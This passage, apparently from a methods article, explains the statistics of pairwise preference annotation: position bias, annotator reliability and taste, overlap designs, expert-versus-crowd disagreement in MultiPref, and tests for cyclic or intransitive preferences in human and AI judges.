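Here $\gamma_a$ is annotator *a*'s lean towards the first option, $\alpha_a$ is their reliability (how strongly their choices follow the score difference), and $\delta_{ai}$ is how much more they like item *i* than the common score implies. Lamparth and colleagues' model has the first two terms. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) uses a linear model with position ($\gamma_a$) and taste ($\delta_{ai}$) terms but no reliability term.

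### Position

An annotator with a lean of 0.8 who puts A 0.4 above B chooses A 77 per cent of the time when A comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. If A always came first, the answers would look just like those of someone with no lean who puts A 1.2 above B. When the annotator sees both orders, the average of the two log-odds of choosing A gives the score difference, and half the gap between them gives the lean.

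Randomising the order stops a lean towards one position from favouring either item, but it doesn't remove the effect entirely. In this example, A would win 58 per cent of judgements overall, giving a score difference of 0.34 instead of 0.4. Bradley makes the same point about balancing the two orders, and describes a model in which position multiplies the odds by a constant. Comparing the fit of this model with that of the ordinary one gives a test for a lean, with one degree of freedom.

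An analyst can estimate an annotator's lean toward the first item shown without having them judge the same pair twice. Suppose an annotator judges three pairs, with A shown before B, B before C, and C before A. The three score differences add up to zero, so if the Bradley–Terry model holds for that annotator, the three log-odds of choosing the first item add up to three times the lean.

*Optimal Paired Comparison Block Designs* (Nyarko, 2019) gives a more general condition for products described by features. Its model treats each respondent as a *block* and adds the same constant to all of that respondent's answers. Each answer compares the first option with the second, so the constant acts as a lean toward one position. The lean drops out of the estimates if, for each feature, the first-minus-second differences sum to zero over the pairs the respondent sees. In one of Nyarko's designs, nine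 respondents each compare two products and then compare the same two in reverse order. The condition is exact for a linear model, and carries over to the Bradley–Terry model if the products are equally good.

### Reliability and taste

Reliability is harder to identify because it always multiplies a score difference. Doubling every score and halving every $\alpha$ leaves all predictions unchanged, so the analyst must fix the scale, for instance by setting the average reliability to 1. Whether the analyst can then identify the relative reliability of two pools depends on which pairs each pool judges.

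Suppose crowdworkers compare A, B and C, while experts compare C, D and E. The graph is connected through C, so if both pools are equally reliable, the data put all five items on a common scale. But if reliability can differ between pools, close expert scores for D and E may mean that the items are similar or that the experts are inconsistent. To distinguish these explanations, both pools must measure the gap between the same two items. If the crowdworkers' choices imply a gap of 0.5 and the experts' choices imply 1.0, and the pools have the same tastes, the experts are twice as reliable.

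Pairs in which one item is clearly better are best for measuring an annotator's reliability $\alpha$, although closely matched pairs are best for estimating scores. If the score difference *d* is already known, one judgement by an annotator of average reliability provides $d^2 p(1-p)$ of information about $\alpha$. This is greatest when *d* is about 2.4 and the better item wins 92 per cent of the time. Fifty judgements on such a pair measure $\alpha$ with a standard error of 0.21. For a pair that splits 55 to 45, the standard error is 1.4, which is too large to be useful.

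Sharing one pair leaves a further ambiguity, because the experts may simply feel more strongly about those two items. If the pools share at least three items, the analyst can compare two or more gaps. A difference in reliability multiplies every gap by the same factor, whereas a difference in taste can enlarge one gap and shrink or reverse another. (A pool that felt twice as strongly about everything would still look like a more reliable pool.)

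| Term | Nested pairs | Linked pairs | Crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Lean towards the first option | Identified if the order varies | Identified if the order varies | Identified if the order varies |
| Relative reliability of two pools | Not identified | Identified if they share a clear gap and have the same tastes | Identified if they have the same tastes |
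| Differences in taste between pools | Not identified | Identified only for the shared gaps | Identified for every compared pair |

Penalties can hide a failure to identify these terms, as they can with a disconnected graph. Lamparth and colleagues penalise reliabilities that depart from 1 and keep them between 0.5 and 2. Their assignment had plenty of overlap. Eight clinicians provided 657 sets of ratings on 57 questions, an average of 11.5 per question, so some clinicians must have rated the same question more than once.

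When the model included the annotator terms, the answer that the question's writer considered best always ranked in the top three, but without them it sometimes ranked last. Lamparth and colleagues call this measure less than ideal, and it is a weak test because some of the clinicians who rated the answers had also written questions. The model's offset can't be interpreted as a bias towards the first option, because the pairs came from slider ratings and neither answer in a pair was shown first.

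Xu and colleagues instead assume that most annotators share the common scores, with no individual departures. Their algorithm starts with only the common scores and gradually adds departures for individual annotators, usually the most unusual first. In a task where people judged which of two faces was older, it picked out one annotator whose ranking was close to the reverse of everyone else's. It also picked out one who disagreed with the majority but correctly ranked a 51-year-old as older than a 46-year-old, a pair the common ranking got wrong, so it isn't safe to discard everyone who departs from the majority. The assumption suits a crowd with a few careless members, but it fails when annotators are split evenly between two tastes, because the common scores then have no majority to describe.

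### Sharing pairs among judges

Statisticians met this problem in field and animal experiments before they met it with judges. A litter with too few animals to try every diet can receive only some of them. Yates (1936), in *Incomplete Randomized Blocks*, studied arrangements that spread the treatments evenly over blocks such as these litters, and pointed out that they let the experimenter estimate differences between litters as well as the effects of the treatments. Van Elteren and Noether (1959), in *The asymptotic efficiency of the χ²-test for a balanced incomplete block design*, report that by 1951 Durbin had a test for the case where the blocks are observers who each rank a few of the items, and every pair of items is ranked together equally often.

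*Analysis of AHP by BIBD* (1990) gives an example with seven essays, where each judge has time to read three and compare them in pairs. Seven judges can cover all 21 pairs exactly once, for instance by reading ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC. Any two judges have one essay in common. If each judge sees the three pairs in a circle (A before B, B before D, D before A), each essay also appears first as often as second, as in David's cyclic designs.

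This arrangement saves reading time and has three judges read each essay, but no two judges compare the same pair. If the results don't fit a single set of scores, the analyst can't easily tell whether the judges disagree or the model is wrong.

The statistician R. C. Bose's *linked* designs of 1956, which he devised to test agreement between judges, deal with this by making judges share pairs in a regular way. With four items, three judges are enough:

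| Judge | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–D, A–C, B–D |
| 2 | A–B, C–D, A–D, B–C |
| 3 | A–C, B–D, A–D, B–C |

Each pair goes to two judges, any two judges share two pairs, and each judge sees every item twice. Each judge's four pairs form a ring, so the order can be balanced by showing each item first once and second once. The ring also makes each judge's comparison graph connected. Bradley's test for disagreement between groups requires a connected graph for each group because it fits separate scores to each one. The test can't be run on the nested assignment of crowdworkers and experts, because neither pool compares all three items.

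Educational testing often uses much less overlap between examiners. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) describes 32 examinees who each wrote three essays. If all 12 judges mark every essay, they give 1,152 marks. A reduced plan uses 180 marks, and a minimal one uses only 96, one per essay. Every judge's severity can be estimated even under the minimal plan, because each examinee's three essays go to three different judges, which links the judges through the examinees they share. However, the estimates are much less precise.

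The minimal plan works because each judge's severity is a single number. That plan isn't a good template for preference data, where severity cancels out and a difference in taste can involve a separate number for every item.

Linacre also describes how to repair a nested plan. If one panel has been marking the boys and another the girls, the organiser can switch some judges between panels or send some scripts to the other panel. Running the analysis while marking is under way leaves time to do this. Once the marking is over, only assumptions can link the groups. In another of his examples, two groups of people each did a different task, and the analyst has to assume either that the tasks are equally hard or that the groups are equally able.

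Assuming that groups are equal is reasonable if the organiser allocated people at random, and the same applies to the annotators who judge each pair. When a designer assigns annotators to pairs at random, the annotators for every pair are random samples of the same population, so differences between pairs can't systematically reflect who judged them. Randomising protects the overall percentages at no extra cost, though it doesn't reveal how annotators differ. If only experts judge the medical questions, those pairs aren't randomly assigned across experts and crowdworkers, so the two pools still need some shared pairs.

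Large projects usually have to settle for approximate balance. *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (2018) describes a contest of 201 posters in which each judge reviews five. The contest would need 2,010 judges for every pair of posters to be reviewed by exactly one judge. The organisers don't know how many judges will turn up, so they need a plan that stays connected however many do. Online studies in which annotators drop out need the same kind of plan.

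For studies of agreement, the statistics site AgreeStat describes the simple alternative of picking two raters at random from the full roster for each subject. The resulting measure of agreement is valid for the whole roster, but it varies more than it would if the same two people rated every subject.

For ratings, Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* recommends 30 observations of each element, such as a judge or an examinee. With 30 choices between closely matched items, the estimate of an annotator's bias toward the first option has a standard error of about 0.37 logits, so an unbiased annotator could easily pick the first option anywhere from 33 to 67 per cent of the time. Thirty choices are enough to identify someone who always picks the first option, but not to correct for ordinary biases.

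### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) tested whether the choice of annotator pool matters, using MultiPref because both of its pools judged the same comparisons. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Jha wanted to compare the majority verdict of each pool, but with only two people from each pool there is often no majority, and the two experts disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time.

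The main analysis therefore kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie. Yet Jha got the same ranking of the six models from the experts' verdicts as from the crowdworkers'.

MT-Bench, another set of human judgements, gave similar results when its own authors were compared with recruited experts. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups differed on 30.5 per cent and named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent, but they again ranked six models in the same order.

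How often the pools conflict depends heavily on how the analyst treats split votes. If every split counts as a tie, the pools name opposite winners in only 2.5 per cent of all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons. These must be the same 265 or so cases as the 9.2 per cent, which was a share of 2,885 comparisons. Under the rule that Jha used for the ranking, which breaks splits in favour of response A, the figure is 29.8 per cent, and much of that comes from the rule itself. The ranking was the same under four of the five conventions. The fifth changed the positions of four of the six models, which Jha attributes to the way it interacts with a tendency for response B to win.

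The 9.2 per cent could arise even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. Suppose every annotator picks the better response 80 per cent of the time. When two pairs of annotators are each unanimous, the pairs will still name opposite winners 11 per cent of the time. We could test this better by regrouping the four annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and counting how often those pairs conflict. If the rate were still about 9 per cent, the disagreement would have little to do with expertise.

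The models' win rates offer more evidence of a real difference between the pools. Changing the pool shifted them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A rough calculation that treats the comparisons as independent suggests that two interchangeable pools would produce shifts of only about one point. But a few annotators who judged many pairs and had unusual tastes could also explain the larger shifts.

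Jha used these shifts to estimate what would happen with more models. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so neighbouring models whose win rates are much closer than that could easily swap places. If the models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, changing the pool would have a 28 per cent chance of changing at least one model's rank with six models, 86 per cent with ten and 99.97 per cent with twenty.

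To check the formula, Jha resampled the comparisons and found that at least one of the six models moved in 28 per cent of the resamples. This matches the formula's figure, but the formula assumes even gaps of four points, whereas the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. The formula gives the pair separated by 0.8 points a 38 per cent chance of swapping, and it gives about a 61 per cent chance of at least one swap across all five real gaps. So the match doesn't validate the formula, and the exact probabilities for larger rankings are doubtful. The basic point still holds, because with twenty models in the same range the gaps are about one point, and even small shifts will swap some neighbours.

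Jha acknowledges that both datasets rank only six models and that the estimate assumes independent, roughly normal shifts. Few other datasets could be used to check the estimate. In PRISM, only one participant judges each conversation, and in HelpSteer2, Jha found only aggregated scores without annotator identities.

Jha also argues that a stable ranking should not reassure anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to train a reward model or validate an AI judge. The study tested only the use with AI judges. Three open-weight models agreed with the crowd's verdicts 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts', so whether a judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the developer hired. The order of the responses mattered more, since swapping them reversed 24 to 45 per cent of the judges' verdicts. Reward models may be less vulnerable than Jha suggests,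 because training, like ranking, combines evidence from many comparisons, and any random reversals will partly cancel out.

### A second opinion or a new pair

Overlap costs judgements that could have gone to new pairs. Suppose a designer wants to know how often one model's responses beat another's across a wide range of prompts. On half the prompts, annotators choose the first model's response 80 per cent of the time, and on the other half 20 per cent. The variance between prompts is 0.09, and the variance between annotators on the same prompt is 0.16. If *k* different people judge each of *P* prompts, the variance of the estimated win rate is

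$$\frac{1}{P}\left(0.09 + \frac{0.16}{k}\right)$$

With 1,000 judgements, the variance is 0.00025 for 1,000 prompts judged once and 0.00034 for 500 prompts judged twice. Judging 500 prompts twice is only as precise as judging 735 prompts once, because a second judgement averages out differences between annotators but not between prompts. Spending money on second judgements is better than spending it on new prompts only if preparing a prompt and its two responses costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a judgement. Generated responses usually cost far less than that, but a legal question that an expert has to write may cost far more.

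New pairs also tend to be better for training. If annotators pick the better response 80 per cent of the time, 3,000 judgements on separate pairs could give 3,000 labels, with 2,400 right and 600 wrong. Judging each pair three times and taking the majority would give 1,000 labels, with 896 right and 104 wrong. The larger set is noisier but contains more evidence, provided that the errors are random. The smaller set may be preferable for testing, since each wrong label penalises a model that gave the right answer.

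Overlap matters more when the aim is to compare pools of annotators. If experts and crowdworkers judge the same prompts, differences between prompts cancel, so comparing the pools' average verdicts takes 36 per cent fewer judgements than if each pool has its own prompts. Comparing their verdicts on particular pairs is possible only if both pools judge those pairs.

A designer who mainly wants breadth can still include some overlap. If 100 of the 1,000 judgements are second opinions, the standard error of the win rate rises by only about 3.5 per cent. To learn whether disagreement comes from the pools, the designer must get some second opinions from the same pool as the first and others from the other pool. The designer should choose the pairs at random, because picking ones that look difficult would give a misleading disagreement rate for the rest. It also isn't clear which pairs would be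 difficult, since Jha found that the two pools disagreed about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were close.

But scattered second opinions are a weak way to detect differences in taste. Even with the opposed pools in the first table, two people from different pools would disagree on only 56 per cent of pairs, compared with 44 per cent for two people from the same pool. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 400 double-judged pairs of each kind, or 1,600 judgements. The crossed assignment revealed a 33-point gap with only 120 judgements, because it put all of them on two pairs and recorded which item each pool preferred. It covered only those two pairs, though, so a designer who doesn't know where the pools differ might spread a few second opinions widely and then have both pools judge a small number of important pairs many times.

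## Including closed loops so that cyclic preferences can show

Annotators' choices can contradict a common scale only if some of the compared pairs form a closed loop. Without a loop, the analyst can start from one item and add the others one pair at a time, giving each new item whatever score matches the percentage of times it was chosen, unless that percentage is 0 or 100. With that exception, a chain or a star always fits perfectly, whatever people prefer.

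A designer can count the available checks before collecting any judgements:

$$\text{independent loops} = \text{pairs} - \text{items} + \text{connected parts}$$

For six items, a chain has 5 − 6 + 1 = 0 independent loops, a ring has one, and a complete graph has 15 − 6 + 1 = 10. Two separate triangles have 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 independent loops, so an analyst can check each triangle for a cycle even though the design doesn't put all six items on a common scale. The complete graph contains twenty triangles, but only ten are independent, so if ten suitably chosen triangles are consistent, the other ten must be too.

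### Splitting choices into scores and a cycle

If scores explain the choices, the log-odds around any loop add up to zero, because $(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0$. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves conversely that if the log-odds around every loop in a connected graph add up to zero, some set of scores fits all the choice probabilities exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a loop with a nonzero sum rules out every reward model that gives each response a single score, however large the model is.

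Suppose annotators choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 65 per cent and A over C 60 per cent. The log-odds are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Going round from A to B to C and back to A reverses the sign of the last one, so the loop sum is 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. If the three pairs have equal numbers of judgements, the least-squares fit spreads this evenly, with 0.4 on each side:

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
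|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The score part corresponds to scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The squares of the observed log-odds add up to 1.52, of which the score part contributes 1.04 and the cyclic part 0.48, or 32 per cent. A Bradley–Terry fit gives nearly the same scores if the choices aren't too lopsided.

If the pair A and C had a tenth as many judgements as each of the other two pairs, the loop sum would still be 1.2, but the fit would assign 1.0 of it to that pair and 0.1 to each of the others. The estimated gap between A and C would rise from 0.8 to 1.4. So the number of judgements on each pair affects the fitted scores, but not whether any scores can fit all three pairs exactly.

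No scores fit this example, yet most people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, so the overall order is transitive. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out when that happens for three evenly spaced items. The order stays transitive if the cyclic part for each pair is less than twice the score gap between neighbours. Beyond that, the cyclic part outweighs the score difference between the top and bottom items, and the majority preferences form a cycle.

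Statisticians therefore distinguish several grades of transitivity, set out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026). If people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, *weak* stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least half the time. *Strong* stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the other two choices. Any set of scores implies the strong condition. The example meets only the weak one, since 60 per cent is less than 73, so an auditor who looked only for circular majorities would miss that no set of scores fits it.

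A cyclic part can also make a Bradley–Terry fit rank the wrong item first. In an example from Xing, A wins 60 per cent of judgements against B and 60 per cent against C, while B wins 88 per cent against C. Most people prefer A to either alternative, but with 100 judgements on each pair, B has 128 wins and A has 120. The fit therefore ranks B above A.

### Triangles and longer loops

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) further divides the cyclic part into two. It treats the log-odds as a flow along the lines of the comparison graph and applies Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that splits flows into components. The *curl* part consists of inconsistencies around triangles, and the *harmonic* part consists of inconsistencies around longer loops that triangles cannot account for.

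For example, the loop from A to B to C to D and back to A has four sides. If annotators also compare A with C, the sum of the log-odds around the four sides equals the sum around triangle ABC plus the sum around triangle ACD, because the log-odds of A over C are subtracted in one triangle and added in the other. If nobody compares A with C or B with D, there are no triangles to check, but the four sides may still be inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues give a similar example with a ring of six items.

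In a complete graph every loop breaks up into triangles, so checking the triangles is enough. Okahara and colleagues give a weaker condition that also works: every loop of four or more items must have a shortcut, meaning a compared pair that joins two items not next to each other in the loop. Designs with the same number of pairs can differ a lot in this respect:

| Design for six items | Pairs | Independent loops | Made up of triangles | Longer loops only |
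|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two triangles and a bridge | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Circle with steps of 1 and 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Circle with steps of 2 and 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Line, each item with the next two | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All pairs | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The circle with steps of 1 and 3 estimates scores more efficiently than David's other nine-pair design, but it contains no triangles. It can still reveal a misfit around its loops of four items.

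Jiang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent triangles usually involve items of similar rank. People might disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The broad ranking would then be reliable even though the order within each group was not. This pattern is useful to look for, but inconsistent triangles may also include items far apart in the ranking.

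Whether an inconsistency appears as a triangle or a longer loop also depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose preferences run 2 to 1 all the way round a ring of six items, A to F, so the loop sum is 6 × ln 2, or about 4.16. Comparing A with C, D and E as well would divide the ring into four triangles. Whatever people chose on the new pairs, the four triangle sums would add up to 4.16, so at least one would be 1.04 or more. A designer who finds an inconsistent long loop can therefore add comparisons across it to help locate the inconsistency.

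Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, extend the split to data from several annotators. They add one part for bias towards the first or second position and another for disagreement between annotators on the same pair. They also recommend choosing each new pair to raise the graph's algebraic connectivity as much as possible. In their experiments, this rule controlled long loops better than choosing pairs at random.

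### Testing whether any scores fit

With real data, a loop sum is never exactly zero, so the analyst needs to test whether the difference from zero could be due to chance. The usual test for choices between two items compares the observed number of wins on each pair with the number that the fitted scores predict. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of independent loops, which was two in Bradley's taste test. The chi-square approximation needs a fair number of judgements on each pair. With fewer, the analyst can simulate data from the fitted scores to see how much misfit chance produces.

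*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops a test for numerical outcomes, such as ratings of how much better one item is than another. Scores are fitted by least squares. For each pair, the squared gap between the average outcome and the fitted difference is multiplied by the number of comparisons, and the test statistic is the sum over all pairs. The degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus (items − 1), which is again the loop count for a connected graph. A chain or star has no loops, so the statistic is always zero. If each pair has only one comparison, the test also needs an independent estimate of the noise, for instance from items that the analyst is willing to assume are consistent.

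The test can detect a misfit even when the compared pairs include no inconsistent triangle, although one of their theorems requires one. By their own formula, a ring of four items has one degree of freedom, and if its four average differences don't add up to zero, the statistic grows with the amount of data.

The test detects small cycles much better than the older method of counting circular triangles. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons for every pair and a cyclic part in only two overlapping triangles. Their test detected the misfit 82 per cent of the time, while the triangle count detected it 8 per cent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The count ignores how strong each preference is, so it can miss a cyclic part that is too small to reverse any majority.

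Spreading judgements thinly weakens the new test as well. In another simulation, the pairs in a chain and two shortcuts had 10 or 20 comparisons each, and the rest had five or fewer. The cycle was in a triangle with many comparisons. A test that used every pair found the cycle 11 per cent of the time, because hundreds of poorly measured pairs added noise. A test that added up the misfit over only the 31 well-measured pairs found it 68 per cent of the time.

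Singh and Davidov also describe a version for Bradley–Terry data, but say it isn't fully satisfactory because it ignores the special nature of yes-or-no outcomes. For preference judgements, the ordinary test of observed against predicted wins is still better.

They applied their main test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected a common scale in every one; the largest *p*-value was 0.045. But the cycles didn't last. A team involved in a cycle had a 51 per cent chance of being in one again the next season, compared with 39 per cent for other teams. The model has no term for home advantage or for changes in strength during a season, and either could produce some of the misfit.

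### How many judgements a cycle takes to find

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. The log-odds on each side are 0.405, so the loop sum is 1.216. With *m* judgements per pair, each log-odds has a variance of about 1/(0.24*m*), and the loop sum has a variance of 3/(0.24*m*), or 12.5/*m*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the cycle in a test at the 5 per cent level, the loop sum must be 2.8 standard errors from zero:

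$$m = \frac{2.8^2 \times 12.5}{1.216^2} \approx 67$$

That makes about 200 judgements for the triangle. About 25 judgements per pair would be enough if the preferences were 2 to 1, but at 55 per cent each pair would need 263. With only 20 per pair, a designer would miss a 60 per cent cycle two times in three, so a test that finds no cycle is weak evidence that people's preferences are consistent. Reporting the loop sum with its interval, which at 20 judgements per pair would be about 1.5 either side, is more informative.

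Finding a local problem takes more judgements with a longer loop. A loop of six pairs with the same loop sum as a triangle needs twice as many judgements per pair, and so four times as many in total, because each extra side adds noise. But if the preferences run 60 to 40 all the way round, the loop sum grows with the number of sides, and both loops need about 200 judgements in total.

Detecting a cycle also takes fewer judgements if the designer already suspects which items form it. Suppose the 60 per cent cycle involves three items out of six and the other pairs split evenly. If the designer compares all fifteen pairs and uses the general test with ten degrees of freedom, the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the misfit requires about 137 judgements per pair, or more than 2,000 in all. Testing only the suspected triangle requires a tenth of that total. The designer has to name the triangle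 before seeing the results, because the worst of twenty triangles will often look inconsistent by chance.

### Circles in one person's answers

A single circular set of answers from one annotator is very weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Three pairs can produce eight patterns of answers, and two of them are circular, so someone who tosses a coin for every answer will give a circular set one time in four.

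In 1940, Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting the circular triangles when one judge compares every pair once. Nobody needs to inspect the triangles one by one. As Jiang and colleagues restate the formula, the number of circular triangles among *n* items is

$$\frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} - \frac18 \sum_i d_i^2$$

where $d_i$ is item *i*'s wins minus its losses. For six items the first term is 8.75. A perfectly consistent judge gives differences of 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, whose squares add up to 70, and the count is zero. A judge who gives the items 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins has made four circles. The most possible is eight, and coin tossing produces five on average. A coin-tosser would still produce a perfect ranking 2.2 per cent of the time.

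Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model will still make circles among closely matched items, so many circles don't prove that scores are wrong. The direction of the circles is better evidence. The odds of a circle in one direction against the other equal *e* raised to the power of the loop sum. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for that person, the loop sum is zero and both directions are equally likely. If the person instead prefers each item to the next around the triangle with 60 per cent probability, 21.6 per cent of triangles will be circular in that direction and 6.4 per cent in the other. The total of 28 per cent is close to the 25 per cent expected from coin flips, but one direction is more than three times as common as the other.

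### Three ways a cycle can arise

A cycle in pooled judgements can come from people whose own preferences are cyclic, or from people who are each perfectly consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) shows the second case with a three-rater version of an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. In Condorcet's example, a third of people rank the items A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majorities would be the same if every person had cyclic preferences and chose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time.

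The way annotators are assigned to pairs can create a cycle that isn't in the population's majority preferences. Suppose there are three equally large pools of annotators. Two rank the items A, B, C, and the third ranks them C, A, B. If the first pool compares only A with B, the second only B with C, and the third only C with A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all unanimously. If every pool had judged every pair, A would have beaten B unanimously, and both A and B would have beaten C by 2 to 1. Assigning annotators to pairs at random prevents this kind of cycle but not Condorcet's kind, which is present in the population's majority preferences.

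If each annotator judges all three pairs, the designer can distinguish people with cyclic preferences from consistent people who disagree with each other. In Condorcet's example, nobody's answers are circular. If instead everyone favours the same direction around the cycle by 2 to 1 on each pair, about 30 per cent of people will give circular answers in that direction and 4 per cent in the other. Among forty people, that would be about twelve and one or two.

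Real annotators also waver, as repeated pairs can show, but the difference in direction still helps. If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores and answers each question independently, the two directions around the loop are equally likely for each person and therefore overall, however much people differ. But someone who remembers choosing A over B and B over C may choose A over C just to be consistent, so the three questions, like repeats, are best spaced out.

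Even anonymous percentages can sometimes rule out Condorcet's explanation. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If everyone has a transitive ranking, the three percentages therefore can't add up to more than 200, even if people's rankings change between occasions. Condorcet's example reaches this limit. If annotators assigned at random made each of the three choices 75 per cent of the time, the total would be 225, and some people's choices would have to be cyclic.

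### Experiments on intransitive people

The best-known experiment on individuals is one the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Tversky used five gambles whose chance of winning rose in steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The chances looked almost the same between neighbouring gambles, so people might choose the larger prize. The difference in chances was obvious between the first and last gambles, so people might choose the better chance there, which would complete a cycle. After a preliminary session with eighteen people, Tversky selected eight who seemed likely to behave this way. Each of them judged all ten pairs twenty times. Several showed the predicted pattern, with majority choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity.

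In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that such majorities don't show that anyone has an intransitive preference. One person may rank the gambles differently on different occasions, so that the repeated answers form a Condorcet cycle even if each ranking is transitive. They reanalysed Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, using conditions like the 200 per cent limit, and found that many were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

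That objection is sound, but staying within the limit is also weak evidence of transitivity. Someone with cyclic preferences who chose in the direction of the cycle 60 per cent of the time on each pair would have a total of only 180, which is within the limit. At 75 per cent the total would be 225, but twenty judgements per pair would reveal the violation only about four times in ten. Researchers still dispute how common intransitive people are, as Singh and Davidov's 2024 paper notes. To settle the matter for one person, an experimenter would need many sets of answers covering every side of the loop, all collected while the person's preferences stayed the same.

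Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models compare every pair of 50 items, repeatedly and in both orders. The items were jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, so the models were not judging language-model output. No single set of scores with independent noise could explain the choices, even when the prompt wording and order of presentation were held fixed.

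Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several sets of scores and found that it often predicted new answers better. They interpret the components as different perspectives within the model, which is doubtful in some cases. One model's answers about city populations, where perspectives should hardly matter, required the equivalent of nearly five components, and in their simulations the method recovered up to four components well but not five. For some models and tasks, the fitted mixture had only one component even though the earlier test had rejected a single set of scores, so a mixture can't explain every cycle.

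### Cycles in judgements of AI output

An AI judge's preferences are sometimes intransitive on a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare responses from three language models at a time, averaging over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on about 4 per cent of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8 per cent when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21 to 23 per cent however close the models were in quality, not far below the rate expected from coin tosses. But when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, no three of the 20 models they compared formed a cycle.

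Other studies report much higher figures because they count differently. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) gave four AI judges eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For one judge and one criterion, two thirds of the documents had at least one circular triangle. The share of documents can be this high even when few triangles are circular. Eight summaries form 56 triangles, and if each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being circular, 68 per cent of documents would have at least one. The study concludes that circular triangles were sparse and concentrated in a few documents.

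*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more annotators and under certain assumptions about how their rankings vary, the chance of a Condorcet cycle approaches one as the number of responses to a prompt grows. More responses also form many more triangles, so a cycle can exist somewhere even if nearly all the triangles are consistent.

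*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) instead looks at the share of triangles that are circular. Three AI judges compared cases from datasets used to prioritise homeless people for help, and the share stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. Under a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items, the share should fall towards zero, because each added item widens the range of scores. But if new cases fall within the same range as the old ones, the share should stay roughly constant, so the finding isn't strong evidence against the model.

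Some of the inconsistency comes from how the designer obtains the verdicts. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes a method for making AI judges more consistent and reports that the method cut transitivity violations among sets of five responses by 11 to 37 percentage points.

Human data are scarcer. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs and looked for majority cycles on nine criteria. On each criterion, the rate of cycles was at or below the 21 per cent that random rankings would give. The paper concludes that the designers shared a weak common order and weren't split into factions. The evidence suggests some common order, but it can't exclude two factions, because if 60 per cent of people held one ranking and 40 per cent held the opposite, the larger group would win every pair and no cycle would appear.

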